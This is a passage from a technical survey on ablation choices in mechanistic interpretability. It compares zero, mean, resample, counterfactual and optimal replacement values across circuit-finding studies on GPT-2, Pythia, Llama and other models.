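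Redwood calls this example somewhat unrealistic, but the IOI task has real backup heads, which contribute more when other heads are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well different rankings identify these backups in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with means. The paper's own method, which accounts for other ablations, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all the replacements tested, so the choice of replacement mattered less than it did when heads were ablated alone.

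### OpenAI's defence of the mean

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used mean ablation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. The circuit for closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it has 12 nodes and 9 connections. They set everything outside a circuit to its mean over the pretraining data, so the mean did not preserve context specific to the task.

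Gao and colleagues answer each of Redwood's objections. They argue that an off-distribution value matters only if the circuit depends on the ablated nodes, and that even then it should hurt performance much more often than help. Arbitrary effects should also add noise and make circuits look worse on average. To reduce the risk from missing variation, they also ablate the circuit itself and check that performance collapses.

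That check could miss the problem. In Redwood's example, a search with mean ablation could return M1 and M3 as the circuit, because M3 takes over when M2 is constant. If M1 is essential, ablating M1 and M3 would still break the model. The circuit would then pass both tests even though the intact model uses M2 rather than M3.

They also argue that mean ablation finds more complete circuits than patching between paired prompts, which misses anything the prompts share. In a task about whether a variable holds a set or a string, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching therefore misses the components that copy the name to the end of the prompt, while mean ablation can reveal them. This is a good argument against closely matched pairs, but not against causal scrubbing, which can draw a replacement from any input and so would also change the variable name.

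Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. In early tests, circuits were much less likely to survive when ablated nodes took values from random pretraining inputs instead of the mean. The researchers expect that full confidence will eventually require some form of causal scrubbing. But causal scrubbing can accept a wrong explanation if the replacements help on some inputs and hurt on others by the same amount.

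In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories. Zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation, so Drori used it for the remaining tests. About 10 nodes were enough to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. But the search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 percent accurate on a nonsense task, in which "is" had to follow male names and "when" had to follow female ones.

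In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts where the names had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that did not match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81 percent of the time. Many of the 77 circuits that passed the original test were almost always wrong on these prompts, so they must have used a rule the model did not rely on.

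Drori thinks that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The experiments therefore do not directly test Gao and colleagues' circuits, but they weaken the argument that off-distribution values rarely help. A search tries a huge number of combinations and keeps the best, so it can find the rare ones in which the effects of many ablated nodes cancel out and produce the right answer.

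### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested the choice between components and connections, as well as the choice of replacement value. In their token-copying task, a model reads five tokens and a target, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first five again, and has to predict the target. They ran ACDC with resample ablation on five Pythia models, using tokens from four frequency bands and a mixed control set. Three runs for each combination produced 75 circuits.

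In each model, some connections appeared in the circuits for all five sets of tokens. Keeping only these connections gave an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62. Keeping every outgoing connection of the same components raised accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. For IOI, the stricter test on connections had raised the score instead. Either result is possible because a connection outside the circuit may carry a signal for or against the correct answer.

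They also tested whether connections found for only one set of tokens were specialised for that set. They added these connections to the core and compared the gain in accuracy on that set with the average gain on the others. The table shows the difference between the two gains, and a positive difference suggests specialisation.

| Model | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
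| Pythia 160M | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.016 | 0.068 | −0.001 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.028 | 0.069 | 0.000 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.001 |

The advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampling and in none with the mean. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage probably comes from resampling rather than real specialisation. The table only partly supports this. In the three largest models, the estimated advantage is larger with the mean than with resampling, so the lack of significance with the mean may reflect noisier measurements. Zero ablation does not settle the question either, because in these models adding the connections improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point on any set of tokens.

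Their main conclusion, that the extra connections are mostly not specialised, is more secure. With resample ablation, 81 to 97 percent of the gain carried over to the other sets of tokens, compared with 66 to 96 percent with mean ablation.

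## Choosing the replacement value by optimisation

The scores in the previous section depended on replacement values that researchers had chosen largely by convention. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson choose the value by optimisation instead. They ask how well the model could do at best on a task without a component A. If two replacement values carry no information about the input but one lowers performance more, the extra drop can't be due to losing the component.

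They measure damage with the ablation loss gap:

Δ = E[L(f(x with A ← a), f(x))]

Here a is the replacement value and L measures how far the new output is from the original, usually as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information that the original value carried about the input, while spoofing inserts false information. A spoofed value can make the model treat the input as a different one, or it can conflict with the other components' values, giving later layers a combination they never handled in training.

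Suppose a classifier receives only two inputs, equally often, and relies on a single component to tell them apart. It correctly assigns probability 1 to class 1 for the first input and to class 2 for the second. If the component's information is removed without being replaced, the best output is a probability of 0.5 for each class, with a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong class and the loss is infinite. Resample ablation does this half the time, so its average loss is also infinite.

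The inserted value in this example is one the component often produces, so a replacement can spoof without being off-distribution. Li and Janson argue that almost any replacement inside a network is strictly off-distribution, because the values of different components largely determine one another. An unusual value does no harm if later layers process it as they would the original.

### Why no total ablation does less damage

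A total ablation uses a replacement that is independent of the input. Zero ablation, resampling at random and using the mean over the whole dataset are all total. In a partial ablation, the replacement can depend on the input. Adding noise to the original value is partial, and so is counterfactual ablation, since the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original. By this definition, using the means that Wang and colleagues computed for each sentence template is also partial, because they depend on the input's template.

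Optimal ablation replaces A with the constant a* that gives the smallest loss gap on the dataset. No total ablation can give a smaller gap.

1. Let g(a) be the average loss over the dataset when A always equals a. By definition, g(a*) is the lowest value of g.
2. An ablation that uses a fixed value, such as zero or the mean, has a gap of g at that value, which cannot be below g(a*).
3. An ablation that draws its value at random does so without regard to the input. The average loss for any particular draw a is therefore g(a), and the overall gap is the average of g(a) over all draws.
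4. An average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it, so this gap is also at least g(a*).

The third step fails for partial ablations, which can use a different value for each input. In the extreme case, "replacing" every value with itself gives a gap of zero.

The proof also assumes that the researcher has found the best constant. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which can stop at a value that is good but not the best.

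### When the mean is the best constant

Suppose a component has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, the model adds its value directly to the output, and L is the squared difference. Fixing the component at c then gives

g(c) = E[(c − A)²] = (c − 3)² + 1

| Replacement | Loss gap | Part due to deletion | Part due to spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Value from another input | 2 | 1 | 1 |
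| Mean, 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Optimal constant, 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With resampling, (c − 3)² averages 1 because the other input's value has the same variance. The optimal constant is the mean. Li and Janson show that this holds whenever the output is linear in the component, the loss is squared distance, and the rest of the computation is independent of the component's value.

Language models don't meet these conditions, because their later layers are nonlinear and so is the conversion of logits into probabilities. In the example from the previous section, a component outputs 0 or 2 equally often and a later one computes max(0, x − 1), so the correct outputs are 0 and 1. Replacing the first component's output with its mean, 1, always produces 0 and gives an average squared loss of 0.5, the same as zero ablation and resampling. The best constant is 1.5, which always produces 0.5 and halves the loss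 to 0.25, although the component never outputs 1.5 itself.

### Single components in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, in which the model has to choose the correct name from two. "Counterfactual mean" in the table is the average over the counterfactual prompts, which contain other names.

| Ablation | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
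|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing accounts for at least 89 percent of the damage from zero ablation and at least 67 percent of the damage from mean ablation. The true shares may be higher, because even the best constant can carry some misleading information.

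Optimal ablation's ranking of the components is also the closest to that of counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson consider the best of the earlier measures when good pairs of prompts exist. This supports optimal ablation only indirectly, because nobody knows the true importance of each component. The median ratio of the two methods' gaps is close to 1, but the average gap is more than eight times as large with counterfactual ablation, so counterfactual ablation does far more damage when applied to some components.

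Optimal ablation has the practical advantage of needing no matched prompts. "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of" differ only by the word "not", but it shifts every later token by one position, so swapping hidden states position by position pairs unrelated words. Li and Janson expect this problem to grow as researchers move from artificial prompts to ordinary text.

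### Finding circuits

The best constants for a circuit depend on which connections are ablated. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, would need new constants for every candidate circuit. Li and Janson therefore developed uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which learns the circuit and the constants together. UGS gives each connection a probability of belonging to the circuit. During training, it randomly keeps some connections, ablates others and gives the rest a blend of the real value and the replacement. The gradient with respect to the blend's mixing proportion estimates how much each connection matters. Each component has one constant, shared by all its ablated connections and all token positions.

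They ran UGS separately with each type of ablation. For an IOI circuit with 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, the loss gap under optimal ablation was 32 percent lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62 percent lower than under mean ablation and 88 percent lower than under resampling. The proof doesn't cover the comparison with counterfactual ablation, because that method is partial.

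How good the circuits found by hand looked also depended on the ablation. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap 29 percent lower than the manual circuit on IOI, and 42 percent lower on Greater-Than, the task of completing a year. Under the other ablations, even circuits smaller than the manual ones had gaps 84 to 85 percent lower on IOI and 70 to 84 percent lower on Greater-Than. Li and Janson take this as evidence that spoofing had made the manual circuits look worse than they are. But constants that make up for a circuit's missing parts would also narrow the difference between a good circuit and a mediocre one.

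### Recalling facts

Li and Janson also repeated Meng and colleagues' factual recall experiment in GPT-2 XL, but replaced the subject's embeddings with a learned constant instead of adding noise to them. They trained the constant on 60 percent of the prompts and tested it on the rest. The average probability of the correct answer was 30.6 percent on intact prompts, 12.3 percent with noise and 8.7 percent with the constant. Noise is a partial ablation, so some information about the subject can remain.

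The constant showed more clearly which layers matter. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability, while the peak with noise was 20.2 percent. Restoring windows of five attention layers centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7 percent with the constant and 7.0 percent with noise.

The results also weaken the claim that the subject's last token is uniquely important. With noise, restoring five MLP blocks at that token recovered up to 19.3 percent, more than half of the 33.8 percent recovered by restoring them at every subject token. With the constant, the figures were 11.1 and 35.2 percent.

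Li and Janson trained the constant to minimise the damage that remains after restoring the component, so each effect is close to the largest that component could show. This makes the near-zero effects more convincing than the high peaks.

### What the constant depends on

A constant is optimal only for a particular dataset and loss. If 90 percent of the inputs to the two-input classifier belong to class 1, the best constant produces a probability of 0.9 for that class, and the average loss is 0.33 instead of 0.69, although the component does the same thing. A lower score is reasonable because the component's information matters less when one answer is usually right. But the score depends on the dataset as well as the component, and the constant now encodes the more common answer.

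Li and Janson's loss compares the ablated model's predictions with the original model's predictions instead of the correct answers. If they used the correct answers, an ablated model could perform better than the original by leaving out components that cause errors. The resulting circuit would explain how the model could solve the task, but not why it sometimes fails.

### Whether the constants flatter a circuit

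Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal constants may activate mechanisms the model does not normally use for the task. They doubt that a model has many such mechanisms, because redundancy wastes capacity. The backup heads for IOI show that some redundancy exists.

To test whether constants could make any circuit work, they compared random circuits with those found by UGS. On IOI, random circuits had an average loss of 2.72 with optimal constants, lower than the 4.53 with means but far above the UGS circuit's 0.18. They trained the constants for only 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000, but a smaller test suggested that more training would help the random circuits little. The comparison shows that constants can't make an arbitrary circuit work, though they might still help one that is nearly right.

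*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2026) tested whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. With optimal constants, all four circuits matched at least 99 percent of the model's correct choices. The table shows the percentage of the model's errors that each circuit reproduced. EAP-IG and Edge Pruning are automatic search methods.

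| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 15.2 | 40.6 | 10.0 |
| ACDC | 11.8 | 24.8 | 8.1 |
| EAP-IG | 41.7 | 51.4 | 44.0 |
| Edge Pruning | 11.4 | 17.6 | 15.2 |

The manual circuit with optimal constants is therefore better at the task than the model it is supposed to explain. Zhang and colleagues trained the constants to match the model's full output, but the model made errors on only about 1 percent of the training prompts, so failing to reproduce those errors barely affected the average loss.

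Resampling reproduces more errors, but this doesn't make it the more faithful test. With only two possible answers, a circuit that guesses at random would match about half the errors. Resampling also lowered agreement on correct choices to between 91 and 98 percent.

Missing components seem to cause most of the problem. In a separate test with mean ablation, Zhang and colleagues added 63 attention-head outputs at particular positions to the manual circuit. The share of errors it reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct choices fell by only 0.41 points. On the docstring task, optimal constants gave the manual circuit its highest agreement on both correct answers and errors, so they don't always hide mistakes.

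### Least damage as one test among several

The proof implies that optimal ablation is the most lenient total ablation. A circuit that fails even with the best constants will fail with every other total ablation under the same loss, so its failure is strong evidence that something essential is missing. Passing is weaker evidence that the circuit is complete, because it may still fail when its surroundings vary.

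When shrinking a model, it makes sense to measure the least possible damage from optimal ablation, because the constant can stay in the smaller model as a bias term. Finding which components distinguish John from Mary instead requires a counterfactual prompt that changes only the names. Optimal ablation also cannot replace causal scrubbing, because the constant is the same for every input.

### Replacement values in the MIB benchmark

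Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared several replacements within one circuit-finding method, edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP estimates the importance of the connection from component u to component v as

score(u → v) = (a_u − ã_u) · ∂m/∂a_v

where a_u is the output of u, ã_u is its replacement, and the gradient shows how sensitive the task measure m is to the input of v. This has the same form as wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ), the ideal score for a linear model, so changing the replacement changes the scores directly.

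The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring connections at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model to all of it, and computes the faithfulness ratio from the previous section at each size. CPR is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, the full model's score, and lower is better.

MIB evaluates each circuit with counterfactual ablation, regardless of which replacement the method used to find it. Mueller and colleagues prefer counterfactual ablation because it inserts only values that the component produces on some input.

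They also trained a small transformer to solve IOI with a known circuit. For this model, the table shows AUROC, the probability that a connection in the circuit scores higher than one outside it. This measure doesn't depend on an ablation at grading time.

| Model and task | Measure | Random scores | EAP, mean | EAP, counterfactual | EAP, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | CMD ↓ | 0.75 | 0.29 | **0.03** | 0.30 |
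| | CPR ↑ | 0.25 | 0.29 | **1.20** | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, IOI | CMD ↓ | 0.72 | 0.18 | **0.15** | 0.16 |
| | CPR ↑ | 0.28 | **0.71** | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | CMD ↓ | 0.73 | 0.21 | **0.07** | 0.11 |
| | CPR ↑ | 0.27 | 0.29 | **0.85** | 0.29 |
| Known circuit, IOI | AUROC ↑ | 0.44 | **0.78** | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual replacements rank first in five of the seven rows. They also have a better CMD than means in all 11 model-task combinations where Mueller and colleagues compared the two. On IOI with GPT-2 small, EAP performs nearly as well as the best methods when it uses counterfactual values. With means or optimal constants, it performs worse than a version of attribution patching that scores neurons instead of connections.

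Mueller and colleagues expected this result, because circuits found with counterfactual values are graded with the same kind of replacement. The known circuit doesn't have that advantage, and its counterfactual version comes last of the three. The differences are small and come from a single model, but they suggest that part of the lead in the other rows comes from using the same kind of replacement in both search and grading.

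The low scores for optimal constants are also not a fair test of Li and Janson's method. To save computation, Mueller and colleagues fitted each constant with the rest of the model intact, whereas UGS learns all the constants together with the circuit. They also trained the constants to predict the correct answer instead of the model's own output. Fitting the constants still took too long for the larger models, so there are no results for Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B.

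A later competition kept the same grading. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new circuit-finding methods from three teams. The best results came from averaging the scores of several methods and from discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. One entry reached a CPR of 2.43 on IOI with GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for the strongest version of attribution patching in the original benchmark. Because the competition tested every circuit with counterfactual ablation, its results cannot show whether the new methods would keep their lead with another replacement value.

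## When zero and mean ablation agree in recent models

Many researchers use one ablation, often zero ablation, and repeat the main experiment with another as a check. In several recent models, the results barely change. We can see why by splitting an activation into two parts.

### The constant part of an activation

A component's activation on input x is

a(x) = μ + v(x)

where μ is its mean over a stated set of inputs and v(x) is the difference between this input's value and the mean. Zero ablation removes both parts and mean ablation removes only v(x). The two ablated models therefore differ only in whether later layers still receive μ. If μ is close to zero, or if later layers ignore it, the outputs are nearly the same.

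With the squared loss from the previous section, mean ablation raises the expected loss by the variance of v, and zero ablation raises it by μ² more than that.

| Head | Mean | Variance | Loss with zero | Loss with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

For head A, the two ablations agree on the size of the effect. For heads A and B, they agree on the ranking but not on both sizes. When head C is included, they also disagree on the ranking, because C comes first with zero ablation and last with mean ablation. A researcher who only wants to know whether all three heads matter would reach the same conclusion with either ablation.

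Some real heads may resemble head C. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) zeroed one head in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and accuracy fell by 47 points on coding tasks and 13 points on general benchmarks. In a small set of tests, this head attended almost entirely to the special token that starts every prompt. Because that token is always the same, the head's output should barely vary, and mean ablation should do little damage. However, the paper reports only zero ablation for this head.

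Zeroing even a few heads can make a model fail every question on a benchmark. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed groups of roughly five to ten heads in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Zeroing heads that had become active through reasoning training lowered the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30.0 to 26.6 percent. Zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions lowered the scores on AIME 2024 and three other benchmarks to 0. The model may need the constant output of some of these heads to produce sensible text on any task. If so, mean ablation would do much less damage, because it keeps that output.

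### Grammar in seven models

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared zero and mean ablation in seven models in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They studied 67 grammatical phenomena, such as agreement between subject and verb. For each phenomenon, they used 500 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to find the 1 percent of hidden-state entries whose size differed most reliably between the grammatical and ungrammatical versions. They then ablated these entries and measured how often the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability on another 500 pairs.

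Across the 67 phenomena, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. The five models with high correlations had means of about 0.0001 or less, while the means in GPT-2 XL were often far from zero.

The split predicts this pattern, but part of the agreement may come from how the mean was computed. The paper describes a mean over all entries in all layers but doesn't make clear whether each entry has its own mean or the whole model shares one. In a shared mean, positive and negative entries cancel out, so the mean can be close to zero even if individual entries have large means. The test would then have compared replacing values with 0 and replacing them with 0.0001, which could hardly give different results.

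The correlations also say nothing about random entries, which served as the control.

| Average drop in accuracy | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Entries selected for the phenomenon | 7.61 | 7.88 |
| Random entries | 1.68 | 5.82 |
| Difference | 5.93 | 2.06 |

Ablating the selected entries does about the same damage with either method, but the gap between selected and random entries shrinks by almost two thirds under mean ablation. In five of the models, the means are near zero, so switching from zero to mean ablation should change almost nothing. GPT-2 and Gemma must therefore account for nearly all of the extra damage from ablating random entries, about 14 points each. For these two models, mean ablation may have weakened the main result considerably.

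Much of the earlier evidence on ablation comes from GPT-2, including Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing names, most tests of that circuit, and Li and Janson's comparison of single components. The gap between zero and mean ablation may therefore be larger in those experiments than in many newer models. But Gemma 3 is also a recent model, and the grammar experiment ablated entries of hidden states rather than heads or MLP blocks. Researchers still need to check the means of the components they ablate.

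### Effects of the same size

Bair and colleagues' main experiment shows most clearly that zero and mean ablation can have effects of similar size. To find the heads that Llama 3.1 8B needs for arithmetic, they zeroed about 20 of its 1,024 heads at random and measured accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. They repeated this 100 times and used a regression to estimate each head's effect. Then they ablated the five heads with the largest estimated effects and tested the model on the full datasets.

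| Test | Change with zero | Change with mean |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −36.3 ± 5.9 |
| Arithmetic | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −55.4 ± 9.4 |
| General benchmarks | −1.0 ± 0.8 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

Mean ablation, which keeps the constant part of the heads' output, causes about nine tenths of the damage that zero ablation does, and the difference is within the variation between runs. Zero-ablating five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by only 6 points.

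Zero and mean ablation may agree because of what these heads do. Ablating two of them causes most of the damage, and earlier research found that one tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. Their outputs have to change from problem to problem to be useful, so most of the useful information is in v(x).

Bair and colleagues used only zero ablation in the search, so the experiment does not show that the two ablations would select the same heads. Even repeated searches with zero ablation were not very stable. With 100 measurements, they recovered on average only a third of the top five heads found by ablating every head separately.

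### The same conclusion from effects of different sizes

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models use different neurons for different kinds of thinking. They collected 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of prompts with a small difference that changes the answer. For each task, they selected the 0.1 percent of MLP neurons with the highest attribution patching scores, then ablated them while the model did the other tasks.

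The main experiment used counterfactual ablation on six models, and a repeat on Qwen2.5-32B used mean and zero ablation. In each table cell, the number before the slash is the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain, and the number after it is the drop on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
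| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

In all 12 cells, ablating neurons does more damage within their own domain, so the qualitative conclusion holds, but the size of the drop depends on the replacement values. Compared with means, zeros double the drop within the domain for physical reasoning, and counterfactual values make it about eight times as large. The domain with the largest drop also changes, from formal reasoning with counterfactual values or means to language with zeros.

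Han and colleagues expected counterfactual ablation to do the most damage because its values push the model towards the wrong answer. The selection of neurons also favours it, since they were chosen by attribution patching, which estimates the effect of this kind of replacement. Zeros and means are both constants, so agreement between them is weak evidence about replacements that vary with the input, including the resampled values that Redwood Research prefers to means.

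For formal reasoning, mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation, which cannot happen in the squared-loss example. In a nonlinear network, a constant signal from a neuron that should be inactive can do more harm than no signal.

Li and Subramani reached the same conclusion with zero and mean ablation in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of six tasks, they scored a model's parts on 1,000 examples and defined the task's circuit as the parts that ranked in the top 10 percent on at least half of the examples. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and another from individual neurons.

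They first measured consistency, the share of each example's top-ranked parts that belong to the task's circuit. The median was 88.6 percent for heads and blocks but only 3.9 percent for neurons. Measuring consistency doesn't require ablating the circuit, so the check applies only to their other two measures, necessity and the specificity gap. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses from ablating the circuit than from ablating a random set of the same size, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more points of accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's.

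| Measure | Heads and blocks, zero | Heads and blocks, mean | Neurons, zero | Neurons, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 | 1.6 | 29.4 | 36.1 |

Under both zero and mean ablation, circuits of heads and blocks are important but not specific to their task, while circuits of neurons are both important and specific. The means came from prompts for the task under test, so mean ablation preserves what those prompts have in common. This may reduce the damage from ablating another task's circuit and, for neurons, widen the gap between that and ablating the task's own circuit.

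Zero and mean ablation differ more in some models than they do on average. In Llama 3.2 3B, the specificity gap for neurons was 19.9 points with zeros and 32.2 with means. For circuits of heads and blocks, Qwen3 4B had the largest gap of the five models with zeros (2.7) and the smallest with means (0.4). This doesn't affect the conclusion, because these circuit gaps are all close to zero.

Li and Subramani also compared the accuracy drops from zero and mean ablation across all 180 combinations of model, ablated circuit and test task. The correlation was 0.97 for heads and blocks and 0.86 for neurons. With a different attribution method, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.80. The two ablations therefore largely agree on which circuits, when ablated, lower accuracy most on which tasks.

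### Rankings, and how many heads the test removes

None of these studies ranked individual components under both zero and mean ablation, as Li and Janson did in GPT-2 small. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, by Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), comes closest by comparing four groups of attention heads. They looked for the heads that two Llama 3.2 models use to classify the sentiment of Indonesian text, and tested those heads on Indonesian and four regional languages, including Javanese and Acehnese.

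Their method scores each head by how much the difference between its output and its mean output supports the correct label. The circuit contains high-scoring heads. There are three control groups of the same size: heads with the most negative scores, heads with scores near zero, and random heads from outside the circuit. Nur'aini and colleagues ablated either a group or every head outside it. The table shows averages over the five languages for the 3-billion-parameter model, as percentages of the intact model's accuracy.

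| Group | Accuracy lost without the group, mean | Accuracy lost without the group, zero | Accuracy kept with only the group, mean | Accuracy kept with only the group, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 29.9 | 16.0 | 90.9 | 64.0 |
| Most negative scores | 13.9 | 9.0 | 61.1 | 52.0 |
| Scores near zero | 5.8 | 5.6 | 62.1 | 69.9 |
| Random | 3.1 | −1.8 | 62.2 | 52.0 |

When the test removes a group, the four groups rank in the same order under zero and mean ablation, although the circuit's effect is only about half as large under zero ablation. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the circuit again ranks first under both methods, and only the bottom two groups swap places.

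When the test keeps only one group of heads, the ranking changes. The circuit is far ahead of the other groups under mean ablation, but heads with scores near zero do better than the circuit under zero ablation. Their results under zero ablation range from 46.5 percent in Indonesian to 93.4 percent in Buginese.

The number of ablated heads may explain the difference. Removing the circuit ablates about 52 of the model's 672 heads, while keeping only the circuit ablates about 620. Zero ablation removes the constant part of every ablated head's output, and these losses can add up even if each is small. Mean ablation also has an advantage here because the method that selected the heads measures their outputs relative to the mean.

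Before any fine-tuning, the smaller model classified between 39 and 73.5 percent of test examples correctly, depending on the language, so guessing among the three labels would keep roughly 64 percent of its accuracy on average. With mean ablation, the circuit alone kept 89 percent and the control groups kept 60 to 62 percent. With zero ablation, the circuit kept only 57 percent, so even the best group did no better than guessing. Differences between groups at this level may reflect which label a broken model outputs most often. Nur'aini and colleagues treat the damage from removing a group as the more informative result under zero ablation.

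## Changing one direction of a hidden state

A concept-based explanation uses a direction in hidden space rather than a head or neuron, for example a vector v that represents "harmful request". The concept's activation, usually the dot product vᵀh, measures how strongly a hidden state h expresses the concept. To test whether the model uses the concept, researchers change h along v, keep its components orthogonal to v fixed, and measure how much the output changes. They still have to choose a replacement value for the activation, but it is a single number.

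### The smallest change that removes a concept

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, define a concept's faithfulness as the average change in the output when they perturb the concept in each token's hidden state. They use two perturbations. GRAD takes a tiny step in the direction that raises the activation fastest, so it measures sensitivity, much as saliency does for inputs. ABL removes the concept by finding the state h′ closest to h in which the activation is zero:

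minimise ‖h′ − h‖² subject to vᵀh′ = 0

A Lagrange multiplier λ gives the solution in three steps.

1. Setting the derivative of ‖h′ − h‖² + λvᵀh′ to zero gives 2(h′ − h) + λv = 0, so h′ = h − (λ/2)v. The state moves only along v.
2. Putting this into vᵀh′ = 0 gives λ/2 = vᵀh / vᵀv.
3. Therefore h′ = h − (vᵀh / vᵀv) v.

For h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), vᵀh is 3 and vᵀv is 1, so h′ = (3, 4) − 3 · (1, 0) = (0, 4). GRAD would move the same state to (3 + ε, 4).

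The same derivation works for any replacement value c:

h′ = h − ((vᵀh − c) / vᵀv) v

If the activation averages 2.5 over the data, replacing it with the mean gives (2.5, 4), which moves the hidden state by 0.5. Setting it to zero moves the hidden state by 3 because, as with heads and neurons, this also removes the constant part.

Changing the value of c changes what the experiment measures. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) takes c from a second prompt, which is counterfactual ablation along one direction. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) suggests using the average over samples without the concept, which fits the usual meaning of "absent" better than zero does.

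Zero has a clearer meaning when the activation includes a bias b. TCAV, for example, trains a linear classifier on hidden states with and without the concept and uses vᵀh + b as the activation, so zero is the classifier's boundary. A sparse autoencoder learns many directions, only a few of which are active at a time, and uses max(0, vᵀh + b). This activation is already zero for most inputs, so ABL leaves their hidden states unchanged. With b = −1, ABL moves the state (3, 4) to (1, 4).

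In convolutional networks trained on small photographs, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting the activation along a direction to zero did significantly less damage than setting it to its mean.

Removing one concept can also change another. If a second concept has the direction (1, 1), its activation falls from 7 to 4 when (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) therefore finds the smallest change that sets one concept's activation to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Here the result is (0, 7), which keeps the second activation at 7 but moves the state by 4.2 instead of 3.

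### Testing the measures themselves

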